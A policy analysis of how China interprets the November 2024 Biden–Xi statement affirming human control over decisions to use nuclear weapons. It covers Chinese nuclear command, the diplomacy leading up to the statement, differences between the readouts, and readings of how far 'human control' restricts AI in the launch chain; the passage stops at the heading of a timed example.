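# How China Reads the 2024 Biden–Xi Statement on Human Control of Nuclear Weapons

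## Nuclear command, AI and US–China talks before the Lima meeting

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no text, so this "Lima statement" appears only in the readouts, the accounts of the meeting that each government published separately. Beijing has not defined "human control" for nuclear use and has explained little of its reasoning, so experts disagree about what the statement commits China to.

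That disagreement comes partly from how China commands its nuclear forces, which outsiders only partly understand. It also comes partly from the three years before Lima, when Chinese officials endorsed human control of weapons in general without naming nuclear weapons.

### What a nuclear command system does

A nuclear-armed state needs to detect an attack, inform its leaders, and send their orders to the crews who launch its weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that does this. Radars and satellites detect a possible launch, and analysts use computers to judge whether the signal is real and where the missiles are heading. Leaders then confer and decide how to respond. Their order passes down a chain of command to the crews, who check that it is genuine before acting on it.

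A nuclear command system must provide both "positive control", which means the weapons will fire when the proper authority orders it, and "negative control", which means they will not fire in any other case. These demands conflict. Storing warheads far from missiles strengthens negative control but weakens positive control, while letting a submarine captain launch alone does the reverse.

AI could be used at nearly every step of nuclear command and control. In a 2019 study of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the analyst Elsa B. Kania identified early warning, decision support, targeting and secure communications as parts of China's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) where the PLA was exploring new technologies, including AI, or might later use them. Humans would still decide whether to launch, but these uses would affect their decision, because a leader who relies on radar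 data filtered by AI depends on how well the AI filters it.

Chinese academics have argued both for and against such uses. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) summarised a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which said that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about a rival they distrust. The report also raised the fear that AI would help the United States track mobile missile launchers. That would weaken China's and Russia's ability to strike back, and leaders who doubt that they can strike back come under pressure to strike first. Lu Chuanying, another Chinese scholar in Saalman's survey, warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave people doubting the systems' output in an emergency. These are scholars' views, and no official Chinese document lists the NC3 tasks that China would or would not give to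 AI.

### Who can order a Chinese launch

Most public knowledge of Chinese launch authority comes from PLA textbooks, service histories and military newspapers. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, used these to describe a system in which only the top civilian and military leaders may authorise nuclear use. The central body is the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces. The CMC took direct command of the missile force in 1967. Other services receive orders through regional commands, but the missile force's orders go from the CMC to the force's headquarters, then to a missile base, a battalion and (by 2004) a launch company. Top leaders can also skip levels. A 2024 report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which Saalman cites, likewise concluded that nuclear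 orders would most likely go straight from the CMC to the launch units.

According to Cunningham, the command network that the PLA calls "automated" transmits commands, combines intelligence from several sources and lets distant commanders watch launch preparations by live video. It speeds up the delivery of orders that people have given. Cunningham does not describe a computer deciding whether to launch, though the word "automated" can suggest otherwise.

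In peacetime, Cunningham wrote, China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Missile units received warheads only after the CMC and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had ordered a higher state of alert. Until then, a crew could not fire a nuclear weapon, even if a faulty program gave it wrong information. In the past, when strict control conflicted with the survival of the force, Chinese leaders had chosen control.

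This arrangement fits the pledge China has made since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Under this policy, its forces must be able to absorb a nuclear attack, confirm that it was nuclear, and send an order to the surviving launchers. The PLA therefore built a network in the 1980s to detect nuclear explosions. It also laid several kinds of communication link to its missile units, and officers can carry orders in person if every link fails. Leaders who plan to retaliate after an attack have more time to think, and less need for fast software, than leaders who plan to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air.

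Several of these conditions are changing. In 2019 Cunningham counted three large ground-based warning radars and expected satellite warning to take about another decade. In 2026 Saalman described a layered network of sensors that reportedly includes satellites under development, and a November 2025 government white paper listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. Good early warning would allow China's leaders to launch on warning of an attack. They would have minutes to decide, using evidence from sensors and computers, and a false alarm could lead them to use nuclear weapons first while believing they were retaliating.

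Submarines raise a different problem because no liaison officer can reach a submerged boat that has lost contact. Cunningham noted that this might lead Chinese leaders to consider giving crews launch authority in advance. China has been refitting its Type 094 submarines with a longer-range missile, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), and has given some bombers a nuclear mission again.

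The arsenal is also growing. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, cited estimates of 350 Chinese warheads in 2021 and about 500 in January 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* puts the figure at roughly 600, but disputes the Pentagon's description of these warheads as "operational" because China does not deploy them the way the United States and Russia do. So the peacetime separation that Cunningham described still seems to matter, though her account is seven years old and covers mainly the land-based force.

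### Human control without the word "nuclear", 2021–2023

China made its first proposal on military AI in December 2021. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, the Chinese ambassador for disarmament, had submitted it to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) says that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and requires efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

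The paper does not identify the relevant systems. Its context suggests conventional arms, the only weapons the convention covers. But it also urges major countries to avoid strategic miscalculation and damage to "global strategic balance and stability", terms diplomats normally use for nuclear forces. Readers can therefore interpret the relevant systems as including or excluding nuclear weapons.

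The United States, Britain and France made a more specific joint commitment in August 2022 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. Washington then tried to spread the commitment by putting the same language into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, which it opened to other states in February 2023. It later removed the passage. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained that many governments had welcomed the passage, but that the subject needed "much more discussion" and the passage might have kept some states from endorsing the declaration. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*, which quoted Jenkins, noted that China had not joined the declaration even without the passage.

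In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023) identify the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the Initiative's lead author in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*. The Initiative deals mostly with civilian technology. It calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to military uses, in language close to that of the 2021 paper. Neither document mentions nuclear weapons.

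In November 2023, the United States and China took up arms control and AI separately. On 6 November, US and Chinese officials held consultations in Washington on arms control and nonproliferation. On 15 November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to start government talks on AI.

Before the Woodside summit, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, and Breaking Defense observed that neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout connected AI with nuclear weapons. The American readout did mention addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. According to Huang and colleagues, the Chinese readout was vaguer, listing AI alongside counter-narcotics as an area in which the governments should cooperate.

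### Requests, talks and refusals in 2024

The American request became public on 2 May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" to match the American, British and French commitment. A longer quotation in Fox News shows that Dean was talking about the decision to use nuclear weapons, since he said the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". Reuters, in a dispatch carried by The Edge Malaysia, reported that the Chinese defence ministry did not immediately respond, and that in February Beijing had urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty among themselves.

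The AI talks agreed at Woodside opened in Geneva on 14 May. Liang and Kuramitsu's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (2024) reports that a US spokesperson, asked beforehand whether nuclear command would be a priority, declined to confirm it. The delegations suggest a mainly civilian agenda, since neither side's list in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) includes a defence ministry. The American list has officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese list has officials from the foreign ministry, the science, industry and planning ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

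The American and Chinese accounts of the day differ in emphasis. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) presents the UN as the main channel for governing AI and records a protest against US restrictions on China's AI sector. A fuller Chinese readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, adds the chairs' names but records no agreement. None of these texts mentions nuclear weapons, though Saalman traces the Lima statement back to the Geneva dialogue and the officials may well have discussed the subject in private.

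Meanwhile the other channel had stalled. At the November 2023 consultations, the United States had proposed three measures to reduce risk: advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. By early May 2024, a State Department spokesperson was saying that Beijing had "declined a follow-on meeting", according to a Semafor report relayed by Asia Financial. Jenkins told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the same on 15 May and added that China had given no substantive response to the three proposals. The two militaries remained in contact. The defence ministers met in Singapore on 31 May, and US officials told Liang and Kuramitsu that nuclear weapons were on the agenda.

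China confirmed the suspension on 17 July 2024, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' public transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). Lin said that the United States had continued to sell arms to Taiwan despite repeated Chinese protests, and that this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. China had therefore decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round, for which "the responsibility fully lies with the US". Lin left open the possibility of later contact on arms control if Washington respected China's "core interests". DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) and other news reports described the decision as a halt to nuclear arms control talks, though there had been only one round and China was refusing to discuss a second.

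The official reason, then, is Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, listed the US approvals since the November meeting:

- military electronics and related support worth $300 million in December 2023 and $75 million in February 2024
- F-16 fighter parts worth $300 million on 5 June
- drones and loitering munitions worth $360 million on 18 June

Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing in April. The timing complicates Lin's explanation a little, because American officials were already reporting the Chinese refusal in early May. The June sales therefore cannot have caused it, although the earlier ones could have. The State Department replied that tying the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". Lin's announcement covered arms control consultations and did not mention the AI dialogue.

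China's next opportunity to make a multilateral commitment came on 9 and 10 September 2024, when Seoul hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that produces non-binding declarations. The summit's "blueprint for action" included a passage on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, counted 61 countries that signed and 30, including China, that did not.

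China had still sent a delegation, led by Ma Shengkun, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit the next day, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described the principles the delegation had presented and promised that China would "remain open and constructive". In the transcript, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao does not mention the blueprint or explain why China did not endorse it. The nuclear passage was one of many in the document, so the refusal alone does not show that Beijing objected to it.

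Sources conflict on whether China changed its position at the Seoul summit. Saalman writes that China did not endorse the declaration of the first REAIM summit, at The Hague in February 2023, either. Lee (2024), in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, a Reuters report from Seoul, says that China did endorse it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), published within a month of the Hague meeting, says the same and names Russia as the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not join. The two news accounts are closer to the events and agree with each other, so China probably endorsed the more modest text of 2023 and then declined the more detailed one of 2024.

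There is some evidence of a more direct refusal. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported during the Seoul summit that the White House had earlier disclosed that China was unwilling to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. It quotes Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had helped lead the American team in Geneva. But his quoted words only set out the US position and call on all countries to adopt it, without describing what Chinese officials said or when.

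The United States wrote its position into a directive on 24 October 2024, when Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying framework forbade US agencies to use AI in ways that would take humans out of decisions on nuclear use. The memorandum bound only the US government, and China had still made no matching declaration when the two presidents met in Lima 23 days later.

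## What the Chinese and American accounts of the meeting say

Biden and Xi met in the afternoon at a hotel the Chinese side had picked. By the end of the next day their governments had published several accounts of the meeting, and all the main official ones include the point about human control. The wording of that point barely changes between accounts, but the surrounding text differs considerably, even among the Chinese versions. Someone who reads only one account can therefore get a wrong idea of what Beijing accepted.

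### The official texts

The main account in Chinese is a long dispatch from Lima by Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, which serves as the Chinese-language readout. A Zhengzhou city government website carries the full text. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), follows the dispatch almost paragraph by paragraph. It is time-stamped 08:28 on 17 November, presumably Beijing time, when it was still the evening of the 16th in Lima. Xinhua's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024) is a second English version, with small differences in translation.

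Two other Chinese texts came out the same day. At 09:55 the central government posted a two-sentence Xinhua news item on its website, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). At 12:04 the foreign ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a statement in which its spokesperson wished "to share a bit more on the context for the meeting".

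On the American side, the White House published one readout. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also briefed reporters in Lima, and the White House released a transcript. The texts differ in how much they include about AI:

| Text | AI risk and safety | Human control of nuclear use | Prudence in military AI | AI mentioned in the nuclear clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Yang (Chinese readout) | No | Yes, at the end of a long sentence on AI governance | No | No |
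| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (English readout) | No | Yes, as a separate sentence | No | No |
| Xinhua (short English item) | No | Yes | No | Yes: "instead of AI" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (spokesperson's overview) | Yes | Yes, in one sentence with military AI | Yes | No |
| White House (readout) | Yes | Yes, as a separate sentence | Yes | No |
| White House (Sullivan's briefing) | Yes, in general terms | Yes | No | No, but Sullivan's next sentence makes the link |

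### AI risk and military AI in the Chinese texts

The White House account of the meeting has three sentences on AI. In the first, the presidents agreed on dealing with the dangers that AI systems pose, making AI safer, cooperating more internationally and promoting "AI for good for all". They also affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Finally, they stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

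The main Chinese readout keeps international cooperation, AI for good and the nuclear clause. In both languages, it leaves out AI safety, the risks of AI systems and the whole sentence on military AI. Its list of subjects on which the two countries had made progress since the Woodside summit includes only "AI", while the White House list has "artificial intelligence-related risks".

About three and a half hours after the English readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the spokesperson's overview, which included everything missing from that readout. The ministry wrote that the presidents affirmed the need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and "make AI safer". One sentence contained both the nuclear clause and the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude" in developing military AI. These points come in the same order as in the American readout.

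The overview also suggests that the ministry counted human control of nuclear use among the things Xi and Biden agreed on, not merely among those they discussed. The AI paragraph, which contains the nuclear clause, comes directly after a list of the "common understandings achieved at the Lima meeting" and before the spokesperson turns to the two sides' differences. "Common understandings" is the ministry's English for 共识, usually translated as "consensus". Han and Yang use 共识 for the seven principles of US–China relations that the presidents reaffirmed in Lima, and the English readout calls these principles "common understandings".

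Beijing endorsed all three American points within a day of the meeting, so the main readout's omission of the language on AI risk is not evidence that China rejected it. It is harder to say why the drafters left it out, because the ministry has not explained. They had room for it, since the missing words would have added about thirty to a text of well over a thousand. They probably did not object to the sentence on military AI either, because China had been urging a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI in its own proposals.

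Perhaps the drafters wanted the text that most Chinese readers would see to present AI more as a field for cooperation than as a danger. Xinhua's short item, with a headline about AI cooperation, has the same emphasis. But this is a guess, and Xi's remark in the same readout that AI, like climate change, is a global challenge the two countries should handle together counts slightly against it.

Each government chose what to put in its readout. The American readout omits Xi's four "red lines", which take up a whole paragraph of the Chinese one, and the Chinese readout omits Biden's protest over North Korean troops in Russia. An omission by either government is therefore weak evidence of disagreement unless something else supports it.

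### How the Chinese clause reads

In Chinese the nuclear point is the last clause of a long sentence about AI. The sentence by Han and Yang begins with the two heads of state expressing the view that their governments have had candid and constructive talks on AI governance. It goes on to the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations, and to the need for more cooperation and for AI that does good and benefits everyone. Then it ends with 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. The parts of the clause are:

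- 应维持: "should maintain"
- 由人类控制: "control by humans", or more literally "by humans control"
- 核武器使用: "the use of nuclear weapons"
- 的: a particle that ties the words before it to the noun after it
- 决定: "decision"

The clause is ambiguous because Chinese grammar does not mark how many of the words before 的 modify "decision". If only "the use of nuclear weapons" does, the clause means that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If everything from "by humans" onwards does, the clause means that the two countries should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. Under the second reading, human control would be a policy the two governments had already adopted, and it would apply to "use", which could include more than the decision to launch.

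The official translations settle the matter as far as anything can. The foreign ministry's two English texts, Xinhua's long report and the White House readout all contain the phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The other reading also fits the history poorly, because it requires an earlier decision to uphold, and Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before.

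The ambiguity therefore looks like an accident of Chinese syntax, and nothing in these texts suggests that the negotiators planned it. It could still matter in a dispute, because there is no signed text to specify which language versions are authoritative, as a treaty normally would.

The verb 维持, like the English "maintain", implies that humans in both countries already have this control and should keep it.

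A smaller difference is how the texts introduce the clause. The Chinese clause has no verb of speaking of its own, only "should". In the ministry's English readout, it becomes a separate sentence in which the presidents "stressed the need" for human control. In the overview they "affirmed" it, as in the American text. English versions of the same Chinese account also vary elsewhere for no visible political reason. In the ministry's version of Biden's remarks, American alliances "are not targeted against China", while in Xinhua's version the United States "does not seek to revitalize its alliances against China". These look like the choices of different translators, and the same may be true of "stressed" and "affirmed".

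The position of the clause matters more. In Chinese, the nuclear point is one item in a sentence on AI governance, so the subject is plainly AI even though the clause does not mention it. In English, the point has its own sentence, which could in principle cover any kind of automation, or any other way humans might lose control of the decision. Only the surrounding sentences link it to AI.

Xinhua's short item adds an explicit reference to AI, saying the presidents stressed the need "to maintain human control, instead of AI, over the decision". Foreign journalists also took the sentence to be about AI. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn opened its report with an agreement that humans "and not artificial intelligence" should make decisions on nuclear use. It attributed this to the White House, whose own sentence does not mention AI. Sullivan had also connected the statement to AI, calling it important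 for "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine".

The words "instead of AI" show that China's state news agency understood the clause as a statement about AI, and that the central government was willing to post that version on its website. But the two governments may not have agreed on those words, which are missing from the Chinese dispatch, both foreign ministry texts and the American readout. An editor may have added them to make a two-sentence item understandable. The wording that the fuller texts share is therefore a better starting point for working out which uses of AI the statement rules out.

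### Evidence of an agreed wording

The two governments almost certainly agreed on the wording before the presidents met. From the verb "affirmed" to the end, the nuclear clause is identical in the White House readout and the Chinese spokesperson's overview. The sentences on either side match in content and order, with variations such as "consider carefully" for "seriously consider". Some of the American wording also reads like translated Chinese. The phrase "AI for good for all" is unnatural in English but closely renders 向善普惠 (roughly, "directed to good and of benefit to all").

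The English wording may also match because the ministry's translators copied from the American readout when they prepared the overview. Sullivan's remarks are therefore stronger evidence that the two sides negotiated the wording. In the White House transcript, he told reporters that the leaders had agreed on the point and that "it will be reflected in the readout", which implies that he knew the wording before it was public. A reporter then said that the two sides had obviously negotiated the statement in advance, and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan did not dispute the premise. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied. "We had this agreement today," and he left the reporters "to fill in the gaps".

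Sullivan was more explicit after leaving office. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he wrote that the "simple joint statement" had taken "more than a year of negotiation". If so, the talks began before the Woodside summit of November 2023. That would fit the newspaper report from just before the summit that the two presidents were about to make a pledge of this kind, though Sullivan may have been rounding up. This is also only one side's account, and Sullivan has an interest in showing that the result was hard to get.

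American texts use different terms for the result. Sullivan told reporters that it would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", and in 2026 he called it a joint statement. The readout uses neither term. In it, the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control, which declares a shared view and is close to the Chinese term "common understandings". The difference matters when American officials refer to "the agreement", because the choice of word affects how much the statement binds either side.

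Asked to "put a little more meat on the bone", Sullivan described the statement as one of the "basic principles" from which the two countries could build. He did not define human control or give a procedure for applying it. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would take the matter further.

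A reporter reminded Sullivan that Beijing had declined to endorse the blueprint at the Seoul summit two months earlier, and asked how its stance had changed. "I can't speak to their decision-making," Sullivan said, and suggested asking the Chinese. The Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request from the press, according to Dawn.

### The clause beside Taiwan and the red lines

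The main Chinese readout, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the sentence on nuclear weapons near the end. It opens with Xi's review of four years of relations and the seven lessons he drew from them. In the fourth lesson, Xi lists the red lines he says Washington must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. Further paragraphs cover Taiwan again, trade and technology, cyberattacks, the South China Sea, Ukraine and Korea. Biden's remarks follow, and then the points on which both presidents agreed. The nuclear sentence is the last of these, just before a closing remark that the meeting was candid and constructive.

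It is also short, at 17 words in the English version, compared with about 100 for the lesson on red lines and nearly 70 for the later paragraph on Taiwan. Xi called the red lines "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. American officials had often used "guardrails" to mean military hotlines and other ways of preventing accidents. The readout thus presents political restraint over Taiwan and the Communist Party's rule as the main way to prevent conflict, and gives any measure on nuclear weapons a much smaller role.

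The White House arranged its text differently, placing the AI paragraph fifth of eight, before the disputes over Russia, Taiwan and trade.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two readouts and noted that the Chinese one "relegated" the nuclear line to the last sentence of the main body. It suggested that this might reflect Beijing's reluctance to make an agreement that Washington had been pushing for. That is possible, but the position alone is poor evidence for it. The clause appears late largely because the Chinese readout puts every jointly agreed point after both presidents' own remarks. Even the principles for the whole relationship, to which Beijing attaches great importance, come after those remarks. In the spokesperson's overview, which puts the agreed points before the disputes, the nuclear clause precedes the paragraph on Taiwan.

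The Lowy Institute also observes that the Chinese readout was unusual in giving some of Xi's remarks in the first person, which raises the possibility that its drafters copied them from his speech. The dispatch by Han and Yang supports this. In it, Xi introduces his seven lessons with 我认为 ("I think"), a phrase that the English versions drop. The red lines are therefore part of what Xi personally told Biden. The nuclear clause is attributed to both presidents jointly, and none of these texts includes remarks on nuclear weapons in Xi's own words.

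The Lowy Institute also thought that this was probably the first time a Chinese leader had raised the four red lines at presidential level. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's overview, however, Xi had already set them out for Biden in Bali in 2022. The ministry may have made the history neater than it was, but either way the red lines were the part of the meeting that Chinese officials chose to repeat and explain at length.

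### Coverage in Chinese state media

The Chinese press followed the official emphasis, and most of its reports omitted the nuclear clause. Global Times' *Xi meets Biden in Lima; meeting candid, profound and constructive* (2024) put the red lines in its subheading and gave them a separate section. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in the article that Xi had addressed them to "the entire US government, not just a specific administration". The article drew on the spokesperson's overview for other points but mentioned neither AI nor nuclear weapons.

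In the same newspaper's Chinese edition, *中方强调七点经验启示,美方表示不寻求“新冷战”,世界聚焦中美元首会晤* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did not mention nuclear weapons either. It led with Xi's seven lessons and Biden's assurance that the United States did not seek a new Cold War, then surveyed the foreign press at length, quoting Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* among others. It also cited the American magazine *Foreign Policy*'s judgement that the meeting was meant to prepare a smooth handover, not to reach new agreements, although Sullivan had spent a good part of his briefing presenting a new agreement.

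Xinhua's feature article, *Xi, Biden meet in further move to stabilize relations* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2024), also left out the clause, although the agency had carried it in its dispatches. The article covered tariffs, semiconductors and the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, ran *China, U.S. ready 'to ensure smooth transition of relationship'* (2024), a brief item about keeping channels of communication open. A day later, the *China Daily* report *Presidents Xi, Biden emphasise stabilising Sino-US ties during Peru summit* (Zhang, Su and Chang, 2024) listed all four red lines and set out Xi's position on Taiwan. It mentioned AI once, in a list of subjects on which the two countries had made progress.

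The newspapers quoted six scholars from Chinese institutions in these reports, and none of them commented on the nuclear clause. Five spoke about the overall US–China relationship and the sixth about a speech Xi had given to business leaders. They may not have been asked about the clause. Donald Trump had won the presidential election less than two weeks before, and Chinese editors had good reason to care more about tariffs and Taiwan than about a sentence agreed with a president who had two months left in office. The coverage does not show that Beijing regretted the clause or wanted to hide it, since Xinhua had reported it to a national audience in Chinese and the foreign ministry had published it twice in English. But readers who relied on these news reports, and did not read the official readout to its closing paragraphs, would not have learned that Xi had made any statement about nuclear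 weapons in Lima.

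## Which uses of AI the statement rules out

The sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima rules out letting a machine start a nuclear attack on its own. It is much less clear whether the sentence restricts AI elsewhere in nuclear command, because neither government has defined "control" or said where "the decision to use nuclear weapons" begins and ends. Saalman, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that China's definition of human control "remains unclear". China also publishes so little about its nuclear command that outsiders struggle to tell which stages of a decision the principle would cover.

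According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 other nuclear-armed states had not agreed on definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations either, and the major ones were not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

### Three readings of "human control"

"Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" could mean at least three things:

- On a narrow reading, a person has to give the launch order. It does not matter how that person came to think the order was necessary.
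- On a middle reading, that person also needs information that does not all come from one machine, and enough time to judge it.
- On a wide reading, people have to control every step that informs the order or carries it out.

Neither government has adopted any of these readings by name, and none of them would ban AI from nuclear command altogether. Even the wide reading lets people use AI as a tool if they stay in charge of each step. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, described American practice this way in March 2025, testifying that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping AI subordinate to human authority (quoted in Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

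The narrow reading relies on the word "decision". In ordinary usage, a radar report or a list of targets may lead to a decision but is not one.

The middle reading relies on the word "control". A leader who can only accept or refuse a machine's proposal, and cannot check it, has a veto but arguably does not control the decision. Governments have made a similar point about conventional weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which records the view of states that people need "sufficient information" about a weapon and the setting in which they use it.

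Chinese official usage gives the middle reading little support. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes a July 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, in which China accepted weapons that "could have a high degree of autonomy" as long as they were "always under human control". China's 2021 position paper also required human control of weapons, and added that people should be able to suspend them at any time. American specialists would call a person who can only suspend a weapon "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" has to approve the weapon's action first. Beijing's "human control" of conventional weapons may therefore include looser arrangements than a human in the loop.

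If Chinese officials read the Lima sentence the same way, they could consider a system that launches unless someone vetoes it to be under human control. There is no evidence that they read it this way. The sentence is also about control of a decision, and it would be odd to say that people control a decision that a machine makes by default. But Beijing has published nothing that rules out this reading.

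### Wider wording in the American and Seoul texts

When American and Chinese officials negotiated the Lima sentence, a wider formula already existed. The Arms Control Association gives the wording of each text:

- In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
- In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use.
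- The blueprint of the Seoul summit on military AI, which China did not endorse in September 2024, repeats the three-country formula almost word for word.
- In Lima, two months later, the presidents affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

In the Posture Review, the word "informing" extends the American promise to warning and analysis, and "executing" extends it to the crews who launch the weapons. The promise also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons during a war. The Lima sentence mentions none of these. It does cover more people, because it refers to humans without specifying which ones, whereas the Posture Review is about decisions by the president.

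The wider formula is itself vague because it covers only "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues note that governments have not yet said which actions those are. American texts also differ from one another. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress asked for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions but did not mention the information used to make them. In May 2026, the Trump administration returned to "informing and executing" in a report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States therefore claims to keep people in charge of more steps than it affirmed jointly with China.

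This history favours the narrow reading. The negotiators could have copied "informing and executing" from a text published two months earlier, but they chose shorter wording. Washington may also have wanted a broader commitment at first. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes a *New York Times* report on the 2023 summit that described the issue as "barring the use of artificial intelligence" in nuclear command and control systems. Such a ban would cover a whole class of systems, while the 2024 sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the report is a newspaper's summary, and nobody has published the negotiating drafts that would show who shortened the wording.

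### The launch chain

A nuclear launch in response to an apparent attack has roughly seven steps, and AI could play a part in most of them:

1. Detection: AI could sort the radar and satellite data.
2. Attack assessment: Chinese authors quoted by Su and Yuan expect AI to recognise nuclear attacks faster and more accurately by comparing many kinds of intelligence.
3. Options: planners set out possible responses. Some Chinese authors describe command software that would simulate both sides' forces and give each outcome a probability.
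4. Order: the leaders choose a response.
5. Transmission: AI could reroute the order around damaged links or defend the network from cyberattack.
6. Release: a more autonomous launcher could take over some or all of the launch crew's work.
7. Delivery: AI could help the missile navigate, evade defences and recognise what it is meant to hit.

The three readings cover different parts of this chain:

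| Step | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Not covered | Leaders need evidence from a second, separate source | People control it |
| Attack assessment | Not covered | People must be able to check the result in time | People control it |
| Options | Not covered | Leaders need time to question the options | People control it |
| Order | A person gives it | A person gives it, with information and time | A person gives it |
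| Transmission | No message may go out without an order | As in the narrow reading | People control it |
| Release | No weapon may fire without an order | As in the narrow reading | People control it |
| Delivery | Not covered | Not covered | People control it up to launch, and perhaps in flight |

The narrow reading does limit the use of AI in transmission and release slightly. It rules out software that could generate a launch order or fire a missile without one, because the person at the top would no longer control the decision. Software that only carries or authenticates a real order is still acceptable.

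The wide reading is hard to apply to delivery, because nobody steers a ballistic missile after launch. Su and colleagues write that constant human control from launch to impact is close to impossible for weapons in general. A state that accepted the wide reading would need to decide when "executing" the order ends.

It would also be hard to decide where "informing" starts. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools also feed into them. If an AI model summarises intelligence for some other purpose and the summary ends up in a briefing on a nuclear crisis, the leaders may not know that AI was used.

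### A timed example

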